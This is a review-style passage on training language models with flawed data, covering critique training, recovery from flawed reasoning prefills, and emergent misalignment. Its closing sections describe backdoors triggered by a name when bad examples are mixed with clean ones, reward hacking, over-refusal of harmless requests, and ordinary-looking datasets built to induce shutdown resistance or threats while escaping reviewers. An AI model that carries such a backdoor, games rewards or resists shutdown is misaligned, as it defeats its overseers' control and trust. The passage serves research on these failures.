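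The pairs were meant to correct a shortcut in DeBERTa, a small model that classifies text. It had learned to detect fallacies from a set of news comments, but it often flagged arguments because they contained words such as "therefore" and "studies". For example, it flagged an argument that exercise improves heart health and that the writer should therefore go to the gym more often. Singh added the pairs to the training data and tested the resulting model on 300 arguments, half of them valid. Most were lightly reworded from Reddit discussions. The table also includes an untrained Llama model with two different prompts.

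| Model | Fallacies found (%) | Valid arguments wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa trained on comments only | 84.0 | 64.0 |
| DeBERTa with each pair added once | 100.0 | 36.0 |
| DeBERTa with each pair added three times | 95.3 | 26.7 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B, short question | 98.7 | 54.0 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B, prompt defining both labels | 98.0 | 9.3 |

On new comments like those in the original training data, F1, a score that accounts for both missed fallacies and false alarms, rose only from 86.2 to 86.6. Testing only on such comments would have missed nearly all of the benefit. On the Reddit set, the training reduced both missed fallacies and false alarms, so the improvement did not come simply from flagging fewer comments.

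The size of the improvement is less certain. About 60% of the valid test arguments contained words that tend to trigger false alarms, which makes the original 64% look worse than it would on ordinary arguments. Singh also chose to add the pairs three times after seeing the results on these same 300 arguments. The 36.0% from adding them once is probably the fairer figure, and it is still a large drop from 64%. Singh used only one seed and ran no control with the same number of extra unmatched arguments. Two people who labelled a sample of the pairs disagreed on 16 of 100 arguments.

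The pairs may also contain a shortcut. In the example above, the valid conclusion uses "probably" and the fallacious one uses "must", and the example in the instructions to GPT-4 also uses "must" only in the fallacy. Testing the model on paraphrased pairs would show whether it relies on such words.

The Llama results weaken the case for the method. With the better prompt, a general model that had never trained on the pairs did much better than the trained classifier. That prompt is only a few lines long and mostly defines "valid" and "fallacy", although the paper argues that large models need carefully engineered instructions. DeBERTa costs less to run, which matters when checking millions of comments, but the pairs have not yet been shown to help a model that is already good at the task.

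### A test set with both kinds of flaw

Each of these projects used different tests, so it is hard to compare how well skill on inserted errors carries over. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, provide five sets of long answers in which experts have confirmed and described the flaws. Three of the sets contain inserted errors:

| Set | Subject | Size | Source of the flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
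| Modified TheoremQA | Mathematics, science and finance | 95 questions | GPT-4 inserted them, and the researchers reviewed and revised them |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Science | 191 questions | GPT-4 drafted them, and specialists usually rewrote them |
| Python650 | Programming | 648 problems | GPT-4 inserted bugs into half of the programs |
| Adversarial MedQA | Medicine | 222 questions with reliable answers | GPT-4's own mistakes |
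| CELS | Law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban | 452 arguments | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for both answers to each question |

The errors in CELS fall between the two kinds, because the models had to defend a wrong answer half the time but nobody told them what mistakes to make.

A developer could train a model on inserted errors and test it on all five sets before and after. If it improved on the first three but not on Adversarial MedQA, it would probably have learned to recognise inserted errors, although the change of subject could also explain the result. Such sets also require a lot of checking. *FindTheFlaws* started with 187 TheoremQA solutions and kept only 95 after a review of the corrupted versions. Even then, four of the corrupted solutions reached the correct answer by coincidence.

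### Agents that insert and repair bugs

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues suggested that models could take over the work of inserting bugs. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, did so with a single model that learns both to insert bugs and to repair them. Meta employs several of the researchers, and the paper appeared in 2026 at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The model, a version of Meta's Code World Model with 32 billion parameters, had not yet had any RL. Training works as follows:

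1. The model explores a real software project, works out how to run its tests, and changes the code so that some of them fail.
2. It removes or weakens tests that would reveal the bug, since many real bugs escape the existing tests.
3. A program confirms that the original code passes the tests, that the changed code fails some of them, and that every changed file contributes to the bug.
4. In its second role, the model receives the broken project and a description of the missing tests. It earns 1 point if its repair passes all the tests and loses 1 otherwise. The program first deletes the project's edit history, which could give away the answer.
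5. Some failed repairs become new bugs for the model to fix. These are closer to natural errors, because the model made them while trying to write correct code.

The model also earns a reward for inserting the bug. A bug that fails the checks earns −1, and one that the model always or never manages to repair earns −0.8. For all others, the formula is

> reward = 1 − 1.8 × share of repair attempts that succeed

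The model receives a reward of 0.55 for inserting a bug that a quarter of repair attempts fix, and −0.35 for one that three quarters fix. This formula is meant to encourage the model to insert bugs that are hard but possible to fix. It worked hardly any better than rewarding every bug that passed the checks. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model can learn too little about what makes a bug hard from a single noisy number.

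#### Results on human-written issues

The tests were SWE-bench Verified, with 500 problems from real software projects, and SWE-Bench Pro, with 731 harder ones. In both, the model receives a description in ordinary language, a kind of description it never saw during this training. After training, it solved 10.4 percentage points more of SWE-bench Verified (about 52 problems) and 7.8 points more of SWE-Bench Pro (about 57).

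Any RL on programming tasks might have produced some of that gain, so a second copy of the model provides a more useful comparison. This copy trained with RL on the same projects, but with problem descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. The model that made its own bugs scored higher than this copy on both benchmarks throughout training. This is stronger evidence of transfer than CriticGPT's results, because both the bugs and the form of the task were new.

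The kind of bug mattered too. When simply asked for a bug, the model mostly made one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and learned least from them. Removing large pieces of code worked better, and combining that with undoing past changes to the project worked best. Training only on repairing a fixed collection of bugs from earlier runs gave worse results than continuing to make new bugs. Training only on inserting bugs made the model worse at solving problems.

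In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and said that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. The audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Of the 138 problems it examined that models often failed, at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

Faulty tests affect both copies of the model, so they are unlikely to explain why one did better. Memorisation is a bigger concern, because RL can make a model better at recalling solutions, as may have happened with Qwen on MATH-500. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro makes it less likely that memorisation explains the whole result.

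### From criticising answers to writing them

A model that learns to criticise solutions may also get better at writing its own. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) tested this in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, with natural errors rather than inserted ones. They used 50,000 questions and answers from educational websites, which other models had tidied up. GPT-4o wrote a critique of each answer and judged about 56% of the answers correct. The researchers then used SFT to train smaller models to write the critique when given the question and the answer.

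In the tests, the models solved problems without writing critiques. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. "Best ordinary SFT" is the highest score from training on the website answers, on those GPT-4o had approved, or on GPT-4o's own answers.

| Model | Before training | Best ordinary SFT | SFT on critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 38.2 | 48.6 |
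| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

Critiques gave the models more text to learn from because they are longer than ordinary answers, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B still scored 55.2 when Wang, Yue and Chen trained it only on critiques about as long as ordinary answers. Critique training also improved the model outside mathematics. On MT-Bench, used here to test the model's own replies, its score rose from 4.79 to 6.49, compared with 5.41 for the best ordinary SFT. On a test of following precise instructions, critique training beat the best ordinary SFT by 0.7 percentage points under strict scoring and 1.9 under lenient scoring.

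The gain over ordinary SFT was smallest for DeepSeek, the only model outside the Qwen family. Given the problems with testing Qwen models on familiar mathematics benchmarks, 3.5 points is probably a safer estimate of the gain than 10.4.

It is also unclear whether the flawed answers were necessary. A good critique explains how to solve the problem, so the models may have learned from GPT-4o's explanations. Training only on critiques of correct answers would have tested this, as would adding a known error to each correct answer. About 20% of a sample of 50 critiques contained inaccuracies.

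Learning to criticise did not make the models reliable at checking their own work. When Wang, Yue and Chen had a model criticise and revise its solutions before giving a final answer, it did worse than when it answered directly. It missed errors and flagged correct solutions as wrong.

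## Training models to recover from a flawed start

Other researchers have trained models directly to recover from mistakes, instead of teaching them to write critiques. They prefill the model's answer with flawed reasoning and reward the model only for a good final answer. Nobody points out the error or supplies a correction.

Suppose the prefill in the first notebook problem is "6 × 4 = 28" and the model continues it four times. Three continuations subtract 28 from 50 and answer 22. The fourth goes back to the multiplication, changes 28 to 24 and answers 26, so it earns 1 point and the others earn 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation:

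> recovery: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73
>
> each failure: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

The update therefore makes the fourth continuation more likely. It excludes the prefill tokens because the model did not write them. Otherwise, training would also reinforce "6 × 4 = 28" whenever the model recovered. If all four continuations score the same, the comparison provides no training signal, so a useful prefill has to mislead the model sometimes but not always.

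### Unsafe and over-cautious reasoning

In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied this procedure to safety and called it RECAP. They first measured how easily a prefill misleads a reasoning model. On 313 harmful requests, a 32-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek's distilled series replied safely 72.2% of the time. The rate fell to 35.1% when the model had to continue from the first 200 words of reasoning by the least safe model in the series.

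RECAP's training set has 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. For half of the requests, but none of the mathematics problems, the model has to continue 500 words of flawed reasoning. A weakly aligned model wrote the unsafe reasoning for harmful requests. For harmless requests, the researchers fine-tuned the same model until it tended to refuse, and used its reasons for refusing.

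The control run trained on the same prompts using ordinary RL with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The table gives scores out of 100, averaged over three runs, for two models from the DeepSeek series. Higher is better in every row, including those for harmless requests, where the score measures helpfulness.

| Test | Llama-8B, untrained | Llama-8B, ordinary RL | Llama-8B, RECAP | Qwen-14B, untrained | Qwen-14B, ordinary RL | Qwen-14B, RECAP |
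|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 | 68.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| The same with an unsafe prefill | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 | 49.2 | 80.5 | 98.1 |
| Disguised harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 | 34.4 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| Disguised harmful requests (Fortress) | 60.8 | 68.9 | 86.8 | 57.9 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Harmless requests (XSTest) | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 | 96.0 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
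| Harmless requests (Fortress) | 90.0 | 82.8 | 91.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 97.6 |
| MATH-500 | 81.0 | 82.2 | 83.6 | 86.4 | 88.8 | 90.0 |
| GSM8K | 90.3 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 95.2 | 97.2 | 97.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 70.0 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 |

The disguised requests are the best evidence of transfer, because RECAP scored 12 to 18 points higher than ordinary RL on them even though they came without prefills. On plain harmful requests without a prefill, ordinary RL was already close to perfect and RECAP added little. The paper's headline figures are relative gains over ordinary RL of 12.3% on direct harmful requests, 21.0% on disguised ones and 7.8% on helpfulness, which work out from the table to about 10, 15 and 6 points. RECAP did not hurt performance in mathematics, but its lead over ordinary RL was at most 1.4 points on MATH-500 and one problem on AIME.

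Ordinary RL made the Llama model refuse more harmless requests. RECAP avoided this, probably in large part because it used over-cautious prefills on harmless requests. When Peng and colleagues prefilled only the harmful requests, the model became less helpful as the prefilled share grew. If all the prefills are unsafe, a model can learn to refuse whenever it sees one, and prefilling harmless requests too makes that strategy fail. But a model could still score well on every prefilled prompt by doing the opposite of what the prefill suggests. Including prompts without prefills in training discourages this, and the results without prefills suggest that the model learned more than to oppose the prefill. Testing it on good prefills would be a useful further check.

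In other experiments with the Llama model, safety improved as the prefills of flawed reasoning grew from 100 to 500 words and fell at 700. Prefilling every harmful request worked less well than prefilling some of them, because it gave the model no practice at starting safely on its own. Peng and colleagues also tried prefilling with safe reasoning, which was clearly worse than no prefill because the model could earn its reward by carrying on from the safe start.

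The gains held up against attacks outside the training data. On five kinds of disguised request, models trained with ordinary RL gave safe replies 52 to 71% of the time, and models trained with RECAP did so 79 to 88% of the time. When an attacker repeatedly told the model to start again and inserted flawed reasoning each time, RECAP's score fell only from 98.7 to 97.4 over three rounds. Even without a prefill, the RECAP model stopped to reconsider in 74.2% of its answers on WildJailbreak, compared with 43.9% after ordinary RL.

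### Flawed starts in mathematics

Recovery is harder to train in mathematics because many different lines of reasoning can lead to a right or wrong answer. After RECAP appeared in 2025, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) tried the idea on competition problems in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* They had GPT-4o-mini write a first step with exactly one error. In one example, the step gives the interior angle of a regular polygon as 180n/(n − 2) degrees instead of 180(n − 2)/n.

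Amjith and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 500 problems for 150 steps. Some runs used only calculation errors, such as a flipped sign, and others only reasoning errors, such as a misapplied rule. The control run used the same problems without prefills. The figures are percentages of 100 test problems solved:

| Training | Ordinary problems | Problems with a flawed prefill |
|---|---|---|
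| None | 31 | 20 |
| RL without prefills | 41 | 19 |
| RL with calculation errors | 37 | 21 |
| RL with reasoning errors | 38 | 23 |
| RL with both | 41 | 24 |

Training on both kinds of error did not reduce accuracy on ordinary problems, and it raised accuracy on problems with flawed starts by 5 points compared with the control run. With 100 problems, the standard error of that difference is nearly 6 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. The abstract describes the improvement as substantial, but the discussion section notes that the error bars overlap. The model trained on reasoning errors solved only two more problems than the one trained on calculation errors, and the claim that ordinary RL makes a model easier to mislead rests on a difference of one problem.

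The effect may also be small because the model received little training. It wrote only two continuations per problem, so it learned from a problem only when exactly one of them was right. The model also had instructions to correct any errors it noticed, and even the best version solved 17 fewer problems when it began from a flawed step.

A larger test would measure recovery more precisely. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026), which also trains models on the beginnings of failed answers, uses 131 questions from MATH-500. In its test, a wrong answer is cut at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and the model continues from each point 32 times. A test like this would also show how far into a wrong answer the model can still recover.

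#### Adjusting the length of the flawed start

*DenoiseRL* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a larger project, found clearer gains in mathematics. It took wrong solutions from a weak model with 1.5 billion parameters and used their opening lines as prefills for two stronger models. These lines need not contain a visible mistake, since a solution can take a bad approach before its first false statement.

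The program adjusts the length of each prefill to suit the model. After 16 continuations, it updates the share of the wrong solution that the model will see next time:

> new share = old share + 0.2 × (success rate − 0.75)

The share starts at zero and can't exceed one half. It rises by 5 percentage points if all 16 continuations succeed and falls by 5 points if only eight do.

The tests used ordinary problems without prefills. The figures are averages over four mathematics benchmarks and BBEH, a set of hard general reasoning tasks:

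| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 29.3 |
| GRPO | 39.6 | 43.0 |
| GRPO with the openings of correct solutions | 36.6 | 39.6 |
| GRPO with the openings of wrong solutions | 42.2 | 44.9 |

With DAPO instead of GRPO, the wrong openings added 2.5 and 2.4 points to the two models' scores. Correct openings made both models worse than GRPO alone, which agrees with what Peng and colleagues found for safe reasoning. Results on BBEH were less consistent. Training used only mathematics, yet the four changes in BBEH scores ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.8.

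Part of the benefit may come simply from making the problems harder. When Xu and colleagues used random tokens as the prefill, the smaller model's average score still rose from 39.6 to 40.5, about a third of the gain from using wrong solutions. All these models belong to the Qwen family and may already be familiar with the mathematics benchmarks, so the results call for caution.

### A failed attempt with supervised fine-tuning

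RL takes a lot of compute. Training the model to imitate corrections, by showing it errors followed by their corrections, would take less. The idea has worked for self-driving cars. In one project, a system trained only on correct driving slowly drifted towards the edge of its lane. The developers then randomly shifted the camera's view during training and taught the system to steer back.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried the same with text. In a fifth of the training solutions, a program replaced one to four correct steps with three lines each. For the notebook problem, they might read:

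> 6 × 4 = 28
>
> Ah! I made a mistake.
>
> 6 × 4 = 24

The model's context included the wrong step, but the researchers excluded that step from the loss, so the model learned to write only the second and third lines. They trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. For comparison, they trained the same models on clean solutions alone.

On 1,000 new problems, training with the inserted errors raised multiplication scores by less than 5 points for every model. The Qwen model had little room to improve there because it already reached 92% with clean solutions. In Sudoku, the errors added roughly 10 points for the Qwen and Llama models and nothing for Gemma, so the word "fails" in the title is a little strong for Sudoku.

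The main finding concerns the kind of error the models could handle. Wu and colleagues cut solutions off just after the first error and had the models continue. Some errors came from the program and others from the versions trained on clean solutions, which stand in for the models' own mistakes. The table gives the percentage of errors that the models recognised:

| Model and task | Inserted errors | Own errors |
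|---|---|---|
| Qwen, multiplication | 100 | 78 |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83 | 20 |
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94 | 8 |

The models sometimes recognised an error without correcting it. In multiplication, the Qwen model corrected 99% of inserted errors but only 40% of its own. In a quarter of its failures, it repeated the original mistake. The paper also reports that models almost always repeat the wrong step when they recognise an error but don't correct it, which is not quite consistent with the figure of a quarter.

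#### Why the models missed their own errors

The models could not correct their own mistakes, even though the program inserted errors that were more realistic than most. Wu and colleagues had designed the errors after studying the mistakes that models make, such as forgetting to carry a digit. They then collected 100 faulty multiplication solutions from each model and sampled 10,000 inserted errors for each one. At least 95% of the models' mistakes appeared among the samples, digit for digit.

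Wu and colleagues conclude that a model's errors depend on their context. The program inserts mistakes at random steps, but a model makes its own at steps that are difficult for it. An inserted 28 after "6 × 4 =" conflicts with the 24 that the model would calculate. If the model's own answer is 28, recalculating only produces 28 again. This would explain why the models often repeated their mistakes, even when the researchers made the output more random.

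This also means that the models' own errors occur at harder steps than most of the inserted errors, which were placed at steps the models could do. A fairer test would insert a different error at the steps where the model had failed. If the model corrected those errors no better than its own, the difficulty of the step would explain the result, and the source of the error would matter less.

The paper suggests that its results help explain why RL on a model's own answers works so well for self-correction. But the researchers did not train any of these models with RL, so they can't show that RL would have succeeded on the same tasks.

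### Errors and corrections in pretraining

An older study, *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024), found large gains from training models to imitate inserted errors and their corrections, but it put them in pretraining. It trained small models from scratch on computer-generated word problems with simple arithmetic. Each problem describes quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in each room of a school. The usual mistake is to start calculating a quantity before knowing the quantities it depends on.

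The program inserted this mistake on purpose. Before a step, it could name a quantity that was not ready, add a marker meaning "go back", and then give the correct step. At the highest rate, it had a one-half probability of inserting an error before each step, and it could insert several in a row.

The training problems needed at most 15 operations. On new problems with 23 operations, the model trained on clean solutions reached 78% accuracy, and the model trained with the highest rate of errors reached about 94%. Both models trained on the same amount of text, so the one with errors saw fewer problems. Ye and colleagues also found that the wrong steps did not need to be left out of the loss. When the training data had errors before a fifth of the steps, the trained model went back less than 0.3 times per problem, because correct steps were still more common than any particular error.

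The errors did not have to be genuine either. The researchers also inserted a later step from the same solution too early, without checking whether it was wrong at that point. This worked nearly as well as carefully designed errors, and a developer could do it without understanding the solution.

Adding the same data after pretraining was much less effective. Ye and colleagues started from a model trained on clean solutions and fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains only a small set of extra weights. Accuracy did not improve significantly, even with about as much training as the original pretraining, and the smallest LoRA versions made the model worse. Fine-tuning all the weights did help, but it took at least as much compute as pretraining with the errors from the start.

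Error detection was easier to add. With very little training, a detector reading the model's internal state could tell with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to calculate. But when the model had just made a mistake, this could be detected from its internal state only about 60% of the time. Having the model retry whenever the detector found an error raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%. As in the study by Wu and colleagues, the detection rate was high overall but much lower on the model's own mistakes.

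### Practising on current mistakes

A model's mistakes also change during training, so a collection of its errors soon goes out of date. In *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025) report three rounds of critique training. After the third round, a Qwen model was 32.5% accurate when criticising solutions from the second round and 24.8% accurate on solutions from the third. They take this as evidence that the critiques had not kept up with the model's current mistakes.

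The mistakes that remained after two rounds of training were probably just harder to find, which would explain the figures at least as well. All three critics did worst on the third round's solutions, and the third critic did better on them than the other two did.

SCOP trains a model to criticise and correct its own current answers. The model first learns the format through supervised fine-tuning on critiques by a larger model. In the reinforcement learning stage, it writes a solution, criticises it and then writes several corrections. A correct solution earns 1 point and a correct final correction slightly more. The critique's score is the share of its corrections that are right, so a critique that leads to three correct answers out of four earns 0.75. The model loses a point if simple rules detect an invented claim in the critique.

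Trained with SCOP, DeepSeek-Math-7B solved an average of 68.8% of problems across four mathematics tests, and Qwen2.5-7B solved 78.4%. With the best competing method, which trains on critiques in rounds, they solved 63.4% and 74.8%. SCOP also did better on OCW, a set of university science problems. When the most frequent of 16 answers was scored, Qwen2.5-7B got 59.9% on OCW with SCOP and 54.4% with the competing method.

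The paper also measures how often revision helps. After the initial SFT, the Qwen model corrected 4.4% of its answers and made 5.7% wrong, so revision slightly lowered its accuracy. After SCOP, it corrected 11.7% and made 6.4% wrong. The paper reports a final accuracy of 76.6% alongside these figures, but its main results list 78.6% for what appears to be the same test. The competing methods' scores are the same in both places. Using the lower figure reduces SCOP's lead over the best of them from 3.8 to 1.8 points.

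Bao and colleagues also changed parts of the method. The model's accuracy rose and then fell when it practised on a fixed set of solutions, but kept improving when it practised on fresh ones. Replacing RL with imitation of the model's own successful attempts lowered the averages by 5.3 points for DeepSeek and 6.0 for Qwen.

### Why some attempts work and others do not

The table lists the main differences between these studies. "Ordinary tasks" means tests without a flawed start.

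| Study | Source of the errors | Training | Result on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Inserted by a program | SFT | Little gain in multiplication, about 10 points in Sudoku for two of three models |
| Ye and colleagues | Inserted by a program | Imitation in pretraining | Large gain |
| Amjith and colleagues | Inserted by another model | RL | No gain over ordinary RL |
| Xu and colleagues | Natural errors of a weaker model | RL | About 2 to 3 points over ordinary RL |
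| Peng and colleagues | Unsafe or over-cautious reasoning by other models | RL | Large gain on disguised harmful requests |
| Bao and colleagues | The model's current answers | SFT, then RL | About 4 to 5 points over the best rival |

When a model learns by imitation, the number of weights trained may matter more than the stage of training. Ye and colleagues used the same kind of data in pretraining and, separately, in fine-tuning a model already pretrained on clean solutions. Fine-tuning only a small number of weights failed even with a comparable amount of training, but fine-tuning all of them worked. The RL studies also show that a model can learn to recover after ordinary pretraining, though their starting models may have had an advantage. DeepSeek's distilled models, for instance, had already learned to backtrack.

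The choice between imitation and RL explains less than Wu and colleagues suggest. Imitation worked in pretraining, and RL on inserted errors gave no clear benefit in the small experiment by Amjith and colleagues. The best evidence for RL is the comparison by Bao and colleagues, in which training the model to imitate its own successes worked markedly worse than RL.

The model's own errors don't seem to be essential either. Xu and colleagues compared training on a weak model's mistakes with training on mistakes that the model being trained had made before RL. The weak model's mistakes led to a higher average score, 42.2 against 40.7. The model's own mistakes misled it more at first, but it learned to recover from them sooner. Peng and colleagues got almost the same results when the flawed reasoning came from a small model in a different family.

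More likely, the error must still mislead the model, and the model must work out its own correction. In the RL studies, someone else may write the mistake, but the model writes every attempt at recovery and learns from the ones that succeed. The models in the failed study saw errors they could easily recognise and copied a ready-made correction. This explanation fits most of the results, but nobody has tested it directly. A direct test would compare imitation and RL on the same model and problems, using both inserted errors and the model's own errors at the same steps.

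## When training on bad examples spreads bad behaviour

The recovery experiments gave a model flawed text and rewarded it for overcoming the flaw. Training a model to imitate flawed text is riskier, because the model may learn more than the flaw. Learning to write "6 × 4 = 28" will probably just make it worse at arithmetic, but learning to write answers that harm the user may make it behave badly in conversations unrelated to its training data.

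### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against what its users and developers want. The researchers fine-tuned models on programming requests in which the assistant always replied with insecure code, without being asked to and without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in contexts unrelated to code.

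In a control dataset, users said they wanted insecure code for educational purposes. Models trained on it passed the original tests, so insecure code alone was not enough to spread bad behaviour. Slipping dangerous code to an unsuspecting user is malicious in a way that supplying it for a lesson is not, and training on malicious examples may strengthen the assistant's malicious character as well as its tendency to write insecure code.

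This explanation doesn't cover every case. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, also found emergent misalignment after training a model on harmless answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Popular tastes had no such effect. Li, Cao and colleagues improved a model's mathematics by training it to imitate solutions with half of their digits replaced at random, but they didn't test it on other subjects. The amount of error in a text seems to be a poor predictor of how far its effects will spread.

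Rewarding a model for its own bad answers can do the same kind of damage as training it on bad example answers. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used RL with a judge that rewarded incorrect answers, and the models became more misaligned as training went on. The effect was stronger in models trained only to be helpful than in models with safety training.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that the spread of bad behaviour is less mysterious than it looks. It averages the model's internal states on the training prompts, taken before the model is trained on them, and measures how far a new prompt lies from that average. In all twelve settings tested, which covered insecure code and bad medical, financial and sports advice, the trained model gave less evil answers to prompts that were farther from the training data. A test that uses only distant questions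 may therefore miss most of the bad behaviour.

### Mixing in good examples

Adding good examples is an obvious remedy, and on ordinary tests it appears to work. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with helpful conversations and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the result. They then asked eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. In a second version of the test, a system message told the model to format its answer as a Python string. The figures are percentages of misaligned answers:

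| Model | Share of insecure code | Plain questions | Answers as Python strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1 | 43.3 |

A developer who asked only the plain questions would have approved all four models. Training data with only 5% insecure code still left some misalignment when the answer had to look like code. Training on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code, instead of alongside it, did not remove the misalignment either.

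A topic can also act as the cue. In another experiment, 20% of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

#### When dilution strengthens the effect

In these experiments, training on bad examples alone caused harm, and adding good examples confined the harm to certain prompts. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which bad examples had little effect unless they were mixed with good ones.

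In their main experiment, the researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added to the training data 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the copy answered 72% of questions from Michael in German, and none from anyone else. A hidden behaviour that appears only with a particular trigger is called a backdoor.

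The table shows how often each trait appeared when the trigger was present. The first three rows are for Qwen3-8B and the last is for a small image classifier.

| Trait | Trigger | Bad examples alone (%) | With clean examples added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | The name Michael | 0 | 72.0 |
| Writing as if in the 19th century, after training on obsolete bird names | The name Michael | 8.1 | 71.9 |
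| Misaligned answers, after training on reward hacking | An instruction to care only about passing the grading script | 6.7 | 15.7 |
| Reading other digits as 7 | A white patch in the corner | 9.8 | 60.5 |

The row for reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing the task properly, matters most for safety and shows the smallest effect. The untrained model already gave 4.3% misaligned answers to the same prompts, and the trained models' figures come from the worst point of each run. For this row, Clarke and colleagues also kept the number of examples at 970 by replacing 80% of the bad ones with clean ones, so neither extra examples nor extra training can explain the rise.

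Their explanation is that bad examples alone don't show which feature goes with the trait. Every list in the first experiment combines a number task with the name Michael, and training attributes the German to the task. Clean lists rule this out, which leaves the name. A simple regression model gives the share of the trait that appears in ordinary conversation when the trigger is present:

> share = 1 / (1 + c/b + c/(a + q × n))

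Here b is the number of bad examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q is the similarity of the two tasks, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the original model's influence as equivalent numbers of normal examples, where a is the number showing the task alone and c is the number showing the trigger alone. With illustrative values of a = 50, c = 1,500 and b = 5,000, the share is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples reduces the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises the share to 76%. If the clean examples are unrelated, q is 0 and the share stays at 3%.

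The experiments mostly fit the formula. Removing the names eliminated the German answers. So did replacing all the clean lists with general instructions, although in the reward-hacking experiment some general datasets still had a weak effect. The effect also required enough bad examples, about 500 for Qwen3-8B. The formula fails for very large sets, since Gemma-3-4b learned to answer in German from 50,000 bad lists with no clean ones. Clarke and colleagues tested only two small language models, nearly always with LoRA, so the effect may differ in larger ones.

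A set of corrupted examples can easily meet these conditions. It often pairs every bad text with a clean one, and a program may leave a mark on the bad texts, such as a template or a tag. The summarisation method CoFE adds such a mark on purpose, using a code to label summaries as faithful or unfaithful. An accidental mark could create a backdoor if the model learns to imitate both the clean and the bad texts.

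### Ordinary-looking data with side effects

Reading the data will not reliably reveal such problems. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) looked for datasets that look normal but change a model's behaviour elsewhere. They cite Anthropic's finding that a business skills dataset used to train Claude Opus 4.7 had made the model more dishonest.

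They chose eight target behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user, encouraging drunk driving and acting distressed. One of their methods starts with short descriptions of possible datasets. A model writes about 150 questions and answers from each description, and the method fine-tunes a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on them. It then keeps the descriptions whose datasets do best at producing the behaviour, looking natural and hiding the effect. A model edits these descriptions slightly, and the cycle repeats. Other methods select examples from existing datasets or train a model to rewrite ordinary data.

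The search produced 9,119 candidate datasets, and models trained on 6,575 of them still showed the behaviour when a stronger judge scored the answers. One dataset consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies. Of the final datasets, 72% also had their effect on all five other models tried, the largest with 14 billion parameters. This fell to 53% for the datasets whose effects were hardest to predict, where three judge models had all failed to pick the behaviour from a list.

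Twenty-one machine learning researchers then read a sample of the datasets and predicted which of the eight behaviours each would cause. Most datasets cause several behaviours, and any of them counted as correct, so random guessing would score 50%. The researchers were right 63% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 86%. Training on 67% of the sampled datasets led to resisting shutdown, so someone who gave that answer every time would have beaten the researchers. When only the intended behaviour counted, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 57% of the time and the researchers 21%, against 12.5% for random guessing. Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain under the looser scoring came from answering "resisting shutdown".

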